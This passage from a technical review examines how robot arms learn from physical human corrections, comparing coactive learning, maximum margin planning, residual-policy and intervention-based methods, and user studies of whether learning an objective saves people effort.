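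The approximation also prevents the robot from becoming more certain. If the approximate formula were exact, the belief after every push would be a normal distribution with a new centre but the same variance, α. The hundredth push would move the weights as far as the first if it caused the same feature difference. In the exact version of the example, the variance falls from 0.5 to about 0.14 after ten pushes, so later pushes have less effect.

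The robot learns nothing when nobody pushes it, because the corrected trajectory is then the same as the planned one and the update is zero. Yet a person who watches the cup pass without pushing the robot gives some evidence that the cup's height is acceptable. The exact formula would count this evidence in favour of the current weights.

In practice, replanning compensates for some of these errors. The arm lowers its path after the first few pushes, and the person stops once the cup is low enough. If an update is too small, the person pushes again, and if it is too large, they may push the arm back up. In Losey and colleagues' simulations, the approximate method performed slightly worse than a full QMDP solution, but both outperformed impedance control by much more than that gap.

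A person can't compensate so easily for an update in the wrong direction, which can happen when the designer has left out a feature. Treating pushes as independent is also a problem, because the robot updates at every time step. If someone leans on the arm for half a second, the robot counts that as many separate pieces of evidence, although the person probably had one change in mind.

### The same update in coactive learning

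*Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) had already given almost the same rule without deriving it from a partially observable decision problem. It studies systems that present a result and receive a slightly better one in return. For example, a search engine might show pages A, B, C and D in that order, and the user might click on B and D. The system can infer that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C, which probably isn't the best possible order but is better than the first.

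Their preference perceptron starts with all weights at zero. In each round, it presents the option with the highest weighted sum of features, receives an improved option, and adds the difference in features to the weights. If the presented option is the planned trajectory and the improved one is ξ_h, this is the all-at-once update with α = 1. Jain and colleagues applied the approach to robot manipulation in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016). Bajcsy and colleagues point out that their own rule would match that version if the person changed a single waypoint and the robot didn't spread the change along the path.

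The connection is useful because the preference perceptron comes with a guarantee. In each round, the regret is the difference in reward between the best available option and the one the system presented, judged by the person's true weights. Suppose the person's improvement always closes at least a fraction κ of that gap, and the feature vector of any option has length at most L. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average regret over T rounds is then at most

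2L‖θ‖ / (κ√T).

The proof bounds the length of the estimated weight vector. The presented option was the best one under the current weights, so the improved option can't score higher under them. In the coffee example, the old weights gave the corrected trajectory 0.40 and the planned one 0.45. The feature difference therefore has a dot product of at most zero with the current weights, and adding it increases their squared length by at most 4L². After T rounds, the weight vector's length is at most 2L√T.

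Each improvement also increases θ̂ · θ, the dot product of the estimate and the person's weights, by exactly the reward the person gained in that round. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the total gain over T rounds is at most 2L√T‖θ‖. Since each gain is at least κ times the regret in that round, dividing by κT gives the bound on average regret.

The guarantee holds even if the system doesn't know κ and the task changes in every round. People can also make mistakes, though a correction that falls short adds its shortfall, divided by κT, to the bound. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a version in which corrections only have to be good enough on average, and *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* contains the corresponding result for robot trajectories. The linear reward does matter. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021)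 recovers the coactive update from a broader framework for robotics, but its general bound lets total regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Reducing this to the square root of the number of rounds required the linear form of the policy.

The bound is less impressive for a person correcting an arm during one trip. If L and ‖θ‖ are both 1 and κ is 0.5, the bound is 4/√T. After ten rounds, it guarantees only that average regret is at most about 1.26, when the largest possible regret is 2. It takes 1,600 rounds to bring the bound down to 0.1. The arm may do much better than the bound guarantees.

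The guarantee also depends on conditions that a push can violate. The planner must find the best trajectory under the current weights. Otherwise, the corrected trajectory might score higher under those weights, and the first half of the proof would fail. The corrected trajectory, including any changes made by the deformation formula, must also be better for the person. If the arm is still too high and the person doesn't push, the bound includes the full regret for that round.

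Shivaswamy and Joachims used web search to test whether people's behaviour provides real improvements. They used data from 16 students who answered questions with Google. Independent assessors judged a ranking inferred from the students' clicks to be better than the original for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. This supports the idea of learning from imperfect feedback, but it can't establish how often the bend inferred from a push is an improvement, because clicking on a link is much easier than moving a robot arm in exactly the right direction.

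They also show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Their proof constructs a series of tasks, each depending on a feature that never appeared before. Even if the person always responds with the perfect option, the answer to one task doesn't help with the next. A robot would be in the same position if it had a separate feature for each obstacle instead of one for distance from obstacles.

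### The comparison with maximum margin planning

The rule also derives from work on route planning for outdoor robots. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) sought to replace hand-tuned terrain costs with costs learned from example routes. In one experiment, a planner trained on paths that stayed on the road learned to follow roads in a different part of the map, while training on other examples led it to keep out of sight.

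Their method looks for weights under which the example route beats every alternative by a margin. The required margin depends on a loss, which measures how different the alternative is from the example, such as the number of places it visits that the example doesn't. A route that is nearly identical only has to score slightly worse, while a completely different one has to score much worse. At each step, the method finds the route ξ* with the highest sum of reward and loss. This is the route that most seriously violates the margin, or comes closest to doing so. In its simplest form, the update is

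θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(Φ(example) − Φ(ξ*)) − αcθ̂,

where c is a small positive number and the last term keeps the weights from growing too large. In the online version, the robot plans a route, sees the correct one or a correction to its own, and updates before the next problem.

If the loss is zero, ξ* is the robot's planned trajectory. Removing the last term as well and treating ξ_h as the example gives the all-at-once update. Bajcsy and colleagues call the two methods analogous, which fairly describes the algebra, but the loss is important in the original method. *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007) compared versions with and without it on handwriting recognition. The version without the loss, a perceptron, quickly overfitted the 600 training examples and did noticeably worse on new ones than the version with the loss.

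The theoretical guarantee doesn't carry over either. Ratliff and colleagues show that, if some set of weights satisfies all the margins, the total loss over n problems grows no faster than √(n(1 + ln n)), up to a constant. They warn that the bound would be much weaker if the method didn't require a larger margin for worse routes. Their 2007 paper also considers approximate planners. They can bound the effect of some kinds of error in the update, but acknowledge that such planners cause a different kind. The bound therefore doesn't cover an arm whose planner gets stuck on a decent but suboptimal trajectory.

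The two earlier methods also make different assumptions about a correction. Maximum margin planning treats the example as the best route available, so it finds weights that make every other route worse. The preference perceptron requires only that the example improve on the current route, which fits a push better. The trajectory inferred from a push on the coffee cup dips towards the table and then rises to its old height, so an arm that learned to prefer that path above all others would still carry the cup too high for much of the trip.

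## The view that a push is training data for a policy

Learning weights from a push requires features, a reward and a planner, and many recent robots have none of these. They run a policy, usually a neural network that takes in camera images and the arm's position and outputs the next movements. Engineers train it on recordings of people doing the task. The network has no separate reward weight for height that a push could change, but a push still shows that the policy's action was a poor one in a particular situation, and suggests a better one. Engineers can train the policy directly on that example.

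Treating a push as training data for a policy makes the most sense when nobody knows how to write the features. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, taught an arm to fit a thin, soft belt around two pulleys. The camera gives an ambiguous view of the belt, and the belt resists more as it nears the second pulley. A person holding the arm can feel when the belt reaches the slot. Writing a formula that scores every way of getting it there would be much harder, and a planner would also need an accurate model of how the belt bends and rubs, whereas a policy needs neither the formula nor the model.

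A robot can learn an objective without hand-written features, because a neural network can compute the reward. The robot would still have to plan with that reward, and for soft objects the planning may be the harder part.

### Copying the corrected actions

In behaviour cloning, a small error takes the arm to a position slightly different from any in the demonstrations, where its next error is likely to be larger. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) note in *Expert Intervention Learning* that the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs can grow with the square of the task's length.

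DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects training data in the states the robot visits. The robot follows its own policy, a person supplies the right action for every state, and engineers retrain the policy on all the data so far. Supplying these actions is tedious, and people choose worse ones when their choices don't affect the robot as it moves. In a later version, HG-DAgger, the person takes control only when the robot is going wrong, and the robot learns only from those stretches.

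Pushes can supply such examples, but usually only a few. For each task, Xu and colleagues had 150 demonstrations and collected 50 runs with corrections. When they retrained the policy on both sets, the demonstrations outweighed the corrections. Averaged over several ways of collecting corrections, success fell by 1.67 percentage points on one task and rose by 5 on the other. Training the existing policy further on the corrections alone made its movements erratic and lowered success by 30 points on the first task and 15 on the second.

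A correction may also be a poor action to copy. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed how eight people intervened while simulated robots were learning. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections.

### Adding a small adjustment to a fixed policy

A residual policy leaves the original, or base, policy unchanged and adds a learned adjustment to its output:

executed action = base action + residual.

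If the base policy would move the gripper 3 centimetres forward and the residual is 1 centimetre down, the arm does both.

Xu and colleagues collected the data for their residual through physical contact. A person holds a handle at the end of the arm and pushes while the base policy keeps running. The arm yields like a spring, as under impedance control, with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre. The person can feel where the policy is taking the arm and can shift it without taking over completely. A key on the handle records when each correction starts and ends.

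The residual network also receives readings from a force sensor, and it outputs a target contact force along with the change in position. Positions alone would leave out part of the correction, because the person's hand helped to press the tool against the object. When nobody is pushing, the training data can label the correct adjustment as zero, which trains the network not to change behaviour that is already good.

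Xu and colleagues tested each policy 20 times on the belt task and 20 times on flipping books upright on a shelf. The residual raised success from 40 to 100 per cent with the books and from 20 to 70 per cent with the belt. When the person instead took over a limp arm, the resulting residual did 45 points worse with the books and 30 points worse with the belt. They attribute this to the abrupt change of control, which adds unintended movements to the data.

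Part of the improvement came from combining the pushes with force sensing, which the original robot lacked. A residual without force information reached the last stage in 70 per cent of book trials but finished only 35 per cent, slightly fewer than the base policy.

Physical correction also works on robot hands. In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) let a person move only the failing fingers while a policy trained in simulation controlled the others. They then trained a new policy on the successful runs. The success rate for flipping objects rose from 14 to 86 per cent after a few minutes of correction per object.

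The person may not have to watch the whole time. In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an arm predict its contact forces and stop when the measured forces differed too much from the prediction. The arm then went limp so that a person could guide it. Their software bent the stretch of path before the correction to meet it smoothly, much as trajectory deformation does, and used the result to train a residual policy.

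Many other studies collect corrections by remote control, using devices such as joysticks and 3D mice. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) compared a 3D mouse with guiding the arm by hand during reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error to earn a reward. On four assembly tasks with the same controller, hand guidance required 34 to 64 per cent fewer interventions, and final success was similar. One trained operator gave all the corrections, so the advantage may not hold for other people, and the researchers repeated only one of the four tasks. The arm also couldn't distinguish the operator's force from contact with its surroundings.

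### Learning from the decision to intervene

The all-at-once update learns nothing while nobody is pushing. Spencer and colleagues instead treat the absence of an intervention as mild approval. Their robot learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and chooses the action with the lowest cost. The timing of an intervention divides a run into three parts, each of which constrains the cost:

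| Part of the run | Interpretation | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Well before the person takes over | Good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| Just before the person takes over | Bad | Q(s, a) > B |
| While the person is in control | Better than the alternatives | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ |

B is a fixed threshold, which the researchers set to zero. Training penalises the robot in proportion to how far it violates each constraint.

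Without the first two constraints, the robot would learn only how to recover. An arm could learn to lower a cup perfectly whenever it was too high, but still keep raising it too high. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy trained only on recoveries can do arbitrarily badly at avoiding interventions.

They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn. The method needed 311 samples of human control before the car stopped colliding, compared with 223 for HG-DAgger. By the end of training, the car drove more smoothly, with a jerkiness score of 0.0135, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human driver. The approval signal therefore improved the driving but required more data. The car's cost function was also a weighted sum of hand-written features, such as distance to the nearest obstacle. The method can use a neural network instead,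 but this experiment didn't test whether it works without a feature list.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model why a person intervenes. Someone is more likely to take over if they expect the robot to do much worse than they would, and less likely if taking over is hard work. Here Q is a value, so higher is better, and the probability that a person with action a in mind intervenes is

P(intervene) = Φ(Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a′) − c).

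The average covers the actions a′ that the person expects from the robot, because the person must decide whether to intervene before seeing what the robot does. The number c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the person's action is worth 2 more than the robot's expected action and c = 1, the person intervenes with probability Φ(1), or about 0.84. With c = 3, the probability falls to Φ(−1), or about 0.16.

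If the person is noisily rational, the robot doesn't have to learn Q separately, because the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the person would choose them. If the person would choose one action with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.2, the first action's value is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore train one network to represent the person's policy and another to represent what the person expects from the robot. They fit both networks to when people intervene, and also fit the policy network to what people do. This removes the need for a feature list, but it doesn't entirely remove the objective, since the policy's probabilities still encode how much better one action is than another.

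A real robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through a hole. The original policy had never managed the task, despite 120 demonstrations. After twelve runs in which a person took over with a game controller, the success rate reached 80 per cent. In a separate study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network did.

The method's simulation results are weaker evidence about people because the simulated humans intervened according to the method's own model. Korkmaz and Bıyık also had to choose c separately for each task. They assume that people can accurately predict what the robot will do, but someone seeing the arm for the first time may intervene because they've misjudged what it was about to do.

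### Using corrections to narrow the search

If corrections are often poor actions, a robot can use them to decide where to look for improvements without copying them. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (October 2026) does this with a method called Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC). The robot was a humanoid using one seven-joint arm, and its base policy was trained on about 55 demonstrations per task. In eight to ten further runs per task, a person adjusted the policy's actions with a SpaceMouse, a handheld controller. Nobody pushed the arm, but a push could also supply the difference between the corrected action and the original one.

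The researchers used the corrections to train a gate that switches the residual on and off. It learns to recognise the five time steps before a correction begins. In ten new runs without a person, this gate switched on every time, whereas a gate trained on the corrections themselves never did, because the person's input had already changed the states it learned from. On one task, however, the first gate anticipated only 17 of 36 corrections held out from training.

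The corrections also limit which adjustments the robot can make. The researchers write each correction as a vector r of seven joint adjustments, average the matrix rrᵀ over all corrections, and keep the leading eigenvectors of the result. These are the combinations of joint movements that account for most of the corrections. If people always turned two joints by equal amounts, for example, one direction would be enough, and the robot could search along a line instead of a plane. Two or three directions captured at least 96 per cent of the squared size of the corrections on every task.

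The robot then practises on its own. It tries adjustments in these directions when the gate is on, and reinforcement learning finds the ones that lead to success. The researchers compared the result with the base policy and with a residual that copied the person's corrections, using the same gate. Each policy had 12 attempts at each task:

| Task | Base policy | Copying corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
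| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker into a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Overall, ARC raised success from 33.3 to 75.0 per cent. With so few attempts, the marker result could easily be due to chance. The copying residual could also adjust all seven joints in any way, so the table doesn't show whether ARC did better because of its reward or its smaller search. When the researchers gave a copying residual the same directions and limits as ARC, its typical adjustment was 3.7 times as large as ARC's. That shows the two methods learn different behaviour, but not which succeeds more often.

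ARC works for these tasks because the reward matches what the person counts as success, but it might not for the coffee cup. A downward correction and an equal upward one give the same matrix rrᵀ, so the calculation keeps the line along which people moved the arm but not which way they moved it. Whether the robot learns to move up or down then depends on the reward. If every cup that arrives unspilled counts as a success, the reward doesn't favor carrying it lower. Copying the corrections would preserve the person's preference for a lower cup, along with their mistakes.

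### What the robot gives up

Recent work has greatly reduced the correction data a policy needs, to around fifty runs or fewer, but most of these methods still start from a policy that required dozens of demonstrations or extensive training in simulation. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting corrections only once the base policy succeeds at least 10 to 20 per cent of the time. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2* (2025) instead describes a method that starts from one hand-guided demonstration, after which a slight displacement of the arm is enough to correct the policy. Those corrections are local, however, so lowering the cup at one point may not keep it low later.

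Learning speed has improved less. These neural policies usually learn between runs, whereas an arm that learns objective weights can replan while the person is still holding it. Xu and colleagues tried updating their residual more often, first after 20 correction runs and then after every ten more. Training became unstable, and the final policy failed every time on the book task, while the policy from a single update after all 50 runs always succeeded.

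It is also harder to check what the robot has learned. When an arm learns an objective, anyone who knows the features can read the weights and see, for example, that a push has made height matter more. Xu and colleagues' residual has about two megabytes of trained parameters, none of which has a meaning like that. ARC is easier to inspect, because an engineer can see when the gate opens and which joint movements it allows. But if those movements are vertical, the engineer still can't tell whether people were worried about the cup breaking or hitting a shelf.

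## Does learning the objective save people effort?

A robot arm that learns an objective is more complicated than one that only absorbs pushes or adjusts its path, and it can fail in more ways. The benefit should be that people have to push it less.

In the impedance control example, a person pushes with 20 newtons to hold the cup 10 centimetres below its planned height. If they start three seconds into a fifteen-second trip, they must push for the remaining twelve seconds, a total of 240 newton-seconds (force multiplied by time). If the arm learned to carry the cup lower after two seconds of pushing, the total would be at most 40 newton-seconds.

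A softer spring would save much of the same effort without any learning. At a quarter of the stiffness, the person needs to push with only 5 newtons, which adds up to 60 newton-seconds over the twelve seconds. But they still have to keep their hand on the arm until the cup reaches the table. Force and time are separate kinds of effort, and the time spent pushing is harder to reduce without a lasting change to the plan.

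Learning also saves less effort when the first correction comes late in the trip. Someone who first pushes two seconds before the end gains almost nothing from a robot that takes two seconds to learn. Slow planning reduces the saving too, because the person has to keep holding the arm during the delay. Losey and O'Malley wrote in 2019 that replanning during a task was practical only with a few features, and that it took more than a second for complex tasks.

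### Simulated corrections

Losey and colleagues first compared the methods on a simulated point that carried coffee across a plane. The point's initial objective was only to minimize the length of its path, so it moved in a straight line, but the simulated person wanted the coffee closer to the table. The person guided the point back whenever it strayed too far from their preferred path.

One comparison tested how much the robot loses by using the fast online update instead of the fuller QMDP solution, which keeps a probability for each possible set of weights. To make the QMDP solvable, the researchers allowed only two values for the weight on closeness to the table, 0 and 1. The correct value was 1, and the robot initially gave it a probability of 0.1. They chose the learning rate so that, after the first push, the online estimate of the weight would equal the QMDP's probability that the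 weight was 1.

When the simulated person pushed according to the robot's assumed model, the normalised regret (lower is better) was 0.62 for the online rule, about 13 per cent higher than the QMDP's 0.55. When the person instead guided the point along the desired path, the QMDP robot needed a correction at one fewer time step than the online robot. Both learning robots had much less regret than impedance control.

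The QMDP had an advantage in this test because it only had to choose between two weights, one of which was exactly right. The small gap is therefore good evidence that the approximations do little harm on a simple task. They could do more harm with seven joints and several unknown weights, where the researchers could not compute the QMDP solution for comparison.

A second simulation compared a robot that learned from corrections with one that only deformed its trajectory. The straight path now passed over a laptop, and the person wanted the coffee kept away from it. Both robots used the same formula to bend the path after a push. The deforming robot adopted the bent path as its new plan, while the learning robot used the bend to update its weight on distance from the laptop and then replanned the whole trip. After four corrections, the learning robot avoided the laptop without further help.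 The deforming robot changed its path a little at a time and needed more corrections.

Losey and colleagues write in one sentence that the person expends more effort when the robot learns. This appears to be a slip, since they report the opposite in the caption of the accompanying figure and conclude that learning requires less effort.

The simulated person always knew the right path, noticed every large error and never misunderstood the robot. The robot also had the one feature that mattered. Under these conditions, a robot that can change the rest of its trip should need less help than one that changes its path locally. The simulation confirms that the algorithm has this advantage, but it does not show whether real people push in a way that lets the robot learn.

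### The study with ten people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with a Kinova JACO2 arm and ten people from the University of California, Berkeley. Each person worked with both a learning robot and one that used impedance control, which was identical except that it never updated its weights. The researchers balanced which robot came first, so that practice would not consistently favour either one.

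After a practice task, each person corrected the arm in three tasks:

- The arm carried a cup without keeping it upright, and the person had to stop it from tilting.
- The arm carried the cup too high, and the person had to bring it closer to the table.
- The arm carried the cup over a laptop, and the person had to move it away.

Before each task, the researchers showed participants the robot's original trajectory and the desired one. They asked participants to achieve the desired behaviour with as little physical intervention as possible. Each participant attempted each task twice with each robot.

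Learning reduced the person's effort, the time they spent pushing and the cost of the resulting trajectory. The researchers measured effort by adding up the sizes of the torques that the person applied at all seven joints over the whole trip. The statistics were F(1, 116) = 86.29 for effort, 75.52 for interaction time and 21.85 for cost, with p < 0.0001 each time. An F statistic compares the variation that a factor explains with the variation left over, and it would be around 1 if learning made no difference. A standard conversion implies that, after setting aside the other factors in the analysis, whether the robot learned accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in effort, 39 per cent in time and 16 per cent in cost.

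People may push less because they have given up on a robot, but here the cost fell along with the effort, and it would have stayed high if people had left the cup on a bad path.

The p-values probably overstate the certainty of these results. Ten people each made two attempts at three tasks with two robots, for a total of 120 trips, and the figure of 116 in the statistics suggests that the analysis treated those trips as independent. Someone who pushes hard once will probably push hard again, so twelve trips by one person provide less evidence about people in general than one trip each by twelve people. The effects are large enough that their direction is unlikely to be due to chance, but a sample of ten gives only a rough idea of how much effort other people would save.

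Participants also rated each robot on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores are better. The analysis of these ratings used one score per person for each robot, so it doesn't have the same problem.

| Scale | Impedance control | Learning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| The robot collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 | < 0.0001 |
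| I could anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |

The first two differences are less impressive than they look because they partly reflect that people noticed the difference between the robots. One statement on the understanding scale was that the robot had learned from the person's corrections, which was true of only one robot. A statement on the effort scale was that the person had to keep correcting the robot, which impedance control requires by design.

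The result for predictability is more informative. A second question, about whether the robot's response was surprising, also showed no significant difference (p = 0.37), although the learning robot kept the change people had just made, which might have made it easier to anticipate. One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly, but didn't understand how. If people can't tell what a robot has learned, they may have to watch it more closely, and the study's measures of force and time don't include that effort.

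### What the ten people could not show

The researchers assigned the objective because they could not measure what each participant privately wanted. This let them calculate the cost, but it also removed a difficulty people would face at home. Participants had just seen the correct trajectory, whereas someone watching the arm carry their own coffee may only feel that it is "a bit high" and change their mind about the right height as the arm moves.

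The tasks were also easy to learn. In each one, the robot considered path length and one other feature, and only the other feature's weight was unknown. A push could change that weight by too much or too little, but it could not change the weight on the wrong feature. The researchers calculated cost from the single feature that needed correcting, so if an arm had tilted the cup while lowering it, the tilt would not have added to the cost. A second study by Losey and colleagues had more than one unknown weight, but it compared two learning rules and didn't include a robot that never learned.

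All ten participants were aged 18 to 34, had technical backgrounds and had never used this robot before. They did slightly better on their second attempt at a task with impedance control, but not with learning. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that impedance control may be easier to get used to. Two attempts are too few to show whether practice would narrow the gap.

A larger problem is that the study compared learning with impedance control, which always returns to the old plan, so any robot that kept a correction could have done better on these tasks. For example, an arm could lower its whole path after a downward push without estimating how much the person cares about height. The study therefore supports making lasting changes, but it can't show that the robot needs to learn an objective to make them. Bajcsy and colleagues also didn't test trajectory deformation with people.

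Losey and O'Malley's 2019 study with twelve people comes closest to filling this gap. Their method made lasting changes to the robot's path without learning a reward, and in all three tasks people spent less time correcting this robot than a deforming one. This suggests that people benefit from lasting changes even when the robot doesn't learn the reason for them.

The new method had a smaller advantage over an arm that simply gave way. It saved time in two of the three tasks, but people found the two robots about equally easy to correct (p = 0.743). Compared with such an arm, learning may therefore save people time without making the work feel much easier.

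Learning an objective should have its clearest advantage when the same preference matters in several places, such as when a robot carries a cup past two laptops. None of the three cup tasks tested this. The advantage can shrink when the robot repeats a task and the objects stay put, because it can store the changes to its path from one trip and replay them on the next, as Losey and O'Malley note.

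### Evidence from later studies

Later studies have mostly examined how robots should learn from corrections, not whether learning saves effort. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li and Canberk, 2021) compares ways of interpreting several corrections to the same task. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a study in which 15 people taught a robot using four algorithms, all of which learned.

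A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares people's effort with an arm that learns their objective to their effort with one that only yields or deforms its path. Researchers have gathered larger sets of corrections, but for other purposes. For example, Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from 120 people to test whether a learned value function could identify a person's goal and predict when they would intervene. Better predictions might eventually reduce how much people need to push the arm, but Wang and Fitzgerald didn't measure whether they do.

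Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that the moment when a person intervenes, combined with the initial direction of the push, helps a model infer the goal early. A robot that used this information could save the person effort by taking over before they had guided it all the way to the goal. Timing did little to help the model work out the precise goal after the correction was complete, so the person might still have to finish the movement when accuracy matters.

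The most relevant recent evidence is about how often people choose to push the robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. They told participants that the robot was learning, but its movements followed a fixed script. Without help, it would have succeeded in 25 per cent of trials for half the participants and 75 per cent for the others.

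People made unnecessary corrections in 9.8 per cent of the trials where the better robot was going to succeed, compared with 2.0 per cent for the worse robot. They also failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the worse robot's mistakes, but only 2.8 per cent of the better one's. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people instead held it to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt.

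This could reduce the effort learning saves. Each person supervised 64 trials, so the worse robot needed 48 corrections and the better one needed 16, a reduction of two-thirds. The reported rates imply that people made about 43 and 20, a reduction of only about half. Different people supervised the two robots. Neither robot improved during the study, and people may respond differently to one that gets better as they teach it. Still, a fair test of effort has to count the corrections people choose to make as well as the ones the robot needs.

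A test of whether learning saves effort also has to compare robots at the same quality of work. In the same study, corrections that took more physical effort tended to be more precise, though the relationship was weak. A robot could therefore appear to save effort because people settled for a worse result.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The same people should correct four robots: one that yields, one that deforms its path, one that changes the parameters of its whole path, and one that learns an objective. All four should use the same arm with the same stiffness. The most important comparison is between the last two, because both make lasting changes but only the robot that learns an objective can apply a preference to a different object.

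The experiment should vary the number of places where the preference matters. If the cup passes one laptop, a robot that only changes its path may require no more effort from the person than one that learns an objective. If it passes five, a robot that has learned to avoid laptops may need only one correction, while robots that don't learn may need up to five. Some trips should also include an object that the robot's features don't distinguish from a laptop, but that the person doesn't mind the cup passing. The learning robot would then wrongly avoid that object, and the experiment could count the extra pushes needed to correct it.

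Participants should decide for themselves how they want the robot to behave. The researchers could check the results by showing each person several recorded trajectories afterwards and asking which they prefer. They should include tasks in which the robot lacks a relevant feature, and repeat some trips after moving the furniture, with each robot keeping whatever it has stored. They could measure how much attention each robot requires by giving people another job at the same time, such as sorting cards.

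Ten people would be too few. A standard test that compares each person's results on two robots needs about 34 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Comparing four robots would require more people, and the analysis should treat each person, not each trip, as the independent unit.

The objective-learning robot is worth its extra complexity if, as the number of laptops grows, it requires less total effort from people than the path-changing robot and its trajectories are no worse. If the two still require about the same effort with five laptops, a designer who only wants to save people effort should choose the simpler path-changing robot.

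## Did the person mean every change the push made?

In the study with ten people, a push could change only one weight, so nobody could teach the robot the wrong preference by accident. With two unknown weights, a push that corrects one can also make the other less accurate. Someone who pushes the robot's arm down towards the table usually tilts the cup as well, and the all-at-once update treats the tilt as deliberate.

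The cup tilts because pushing it down rotates the arm's joints. Suppose the arm reaches out horizontally and has three joints that bend up and down, located 60, 30 and 10 centimetres behind the cup. A downward push of 10 newtons on the cup produces torques of 6, 3 and 1 newton-metres at these joints. If each joint has a stiffness of 60 newton-metres per radian, the joints turn by 0.1, 0.05 and about 0.017 radians. The cup drops by nearly 8 centimetres and tilts by the sum of the three rotations, about 10 degrees. To keep the cup level as it drops, the person has to twist it back by the same amount while pushing. The deformation formula bends the planned trajectory in proportion to the joint torques, so the tilt also appears in the corrected trajectory from which the robot learns.

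In the coffee example, one such push lowered the weight on uprightness from 0.50 to 0.45. Ten of them would bring it to zero, and the arm would then plan its movements without accounting for spills. These errors accumulate, because any tilt makes an upright cup less upright. The person has to notice the problem and twist the cup back, and if that raises the arm, they have to push it down again.

Unintended learning is a change in the weights that comes from a part of the push the person didn't mean. In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018) proposed to reduce it by changing only one weight at each time step. Losey and colleagues later published a fuller derivation and the experiments.

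### Guessing which feature the person meant

The method assumes that, at any one moment, the person wants to change exactly one feature. They can still lower the cup and then straighten it, because the robot makes a new guess at every time step. It has to base that guess on the observed change in the feature counts,

ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r),

which has one entry per feature and often no zeros.

Losey and colleagues begin with what a perfect correction would look like. The planned trajectory ξ_r is the best one under the robot's weights θ̂, so changing a weight changes the plan, and the new plan has different feature counts. For each feature i, let

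J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r)/∂θ̂_i.

J for feature i lists the rates at which all the feature counts would change if the robot slightly raised the weight on feature i and replanned. A perfect teacher who wanted to raise the arm's weight on closeness to the table would push so that the feature counts changed in the direction of J for closeness, or in the opposite direction to lower that weight.

Real people only roughly match these directions. If the person meant to change feature i, the probability of observing the change ΔΦ is

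P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|).

The dot product is zero when the observed change is perpendicular to J_i and grows as the two line up. The absolute value allows for a person who wants the weight to go down. The robot picks the feature with the highest probability, written i*, and assumes the person intended a change along J_i*.

Computing J_i during a push is slow. One way would be to nudge each weight in turn and replan, which for three weights means three extra plans at every time step. Losey and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a change in one weight mainly affects that feature's own count. J_i is then proportional to a list with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else, and |J_i · ΔΦ| reduces to the size of the change in feature i. The robot therefore finds the feature that changed most and updates only its weight:

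θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(0, …, ΔΦ_i*, …, 0).

This is the one-at-a-time update. In the coffee example, the push changed closeness by 0.20 and uprightness by −0.10, so the robot keeps the 0.20 and replaces the −0.10 with zero. With α still at 0.5, the weights go from (0, 0.50) to (0.10, 0.50), compared with (0.10, 0.45) under the all-at-once update.

After a single push, the two robots may well plan the same path. After five pushes with the same effect, the all-at-once robot has a weight of 0.50 on closeness and 0.25 on uprightness, while the one-at-a-time robot has 0.50 on both. The all-at-once robot would then give up as much as two units of uprightness to gain one unit of closeness, while the one-at-a-time robot would give up at most one.

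### A simulated person who pulls the cup closer

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules on the simulated point from their earlier tests. This time there were two unknown weights, one on closeness to the table and one on distance from the person, and both weights started at zero. The simulated person wanted a weight of 0.5 on the table feature and didn't care how far the cup was from their body.

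When this person corrected the point perfectly, both rules found the right weights and produced the same behaviour. A perfect correction in this scene taught the robot nothing about distance from the person, so the one-at-a-time rule had nothing to filter out.

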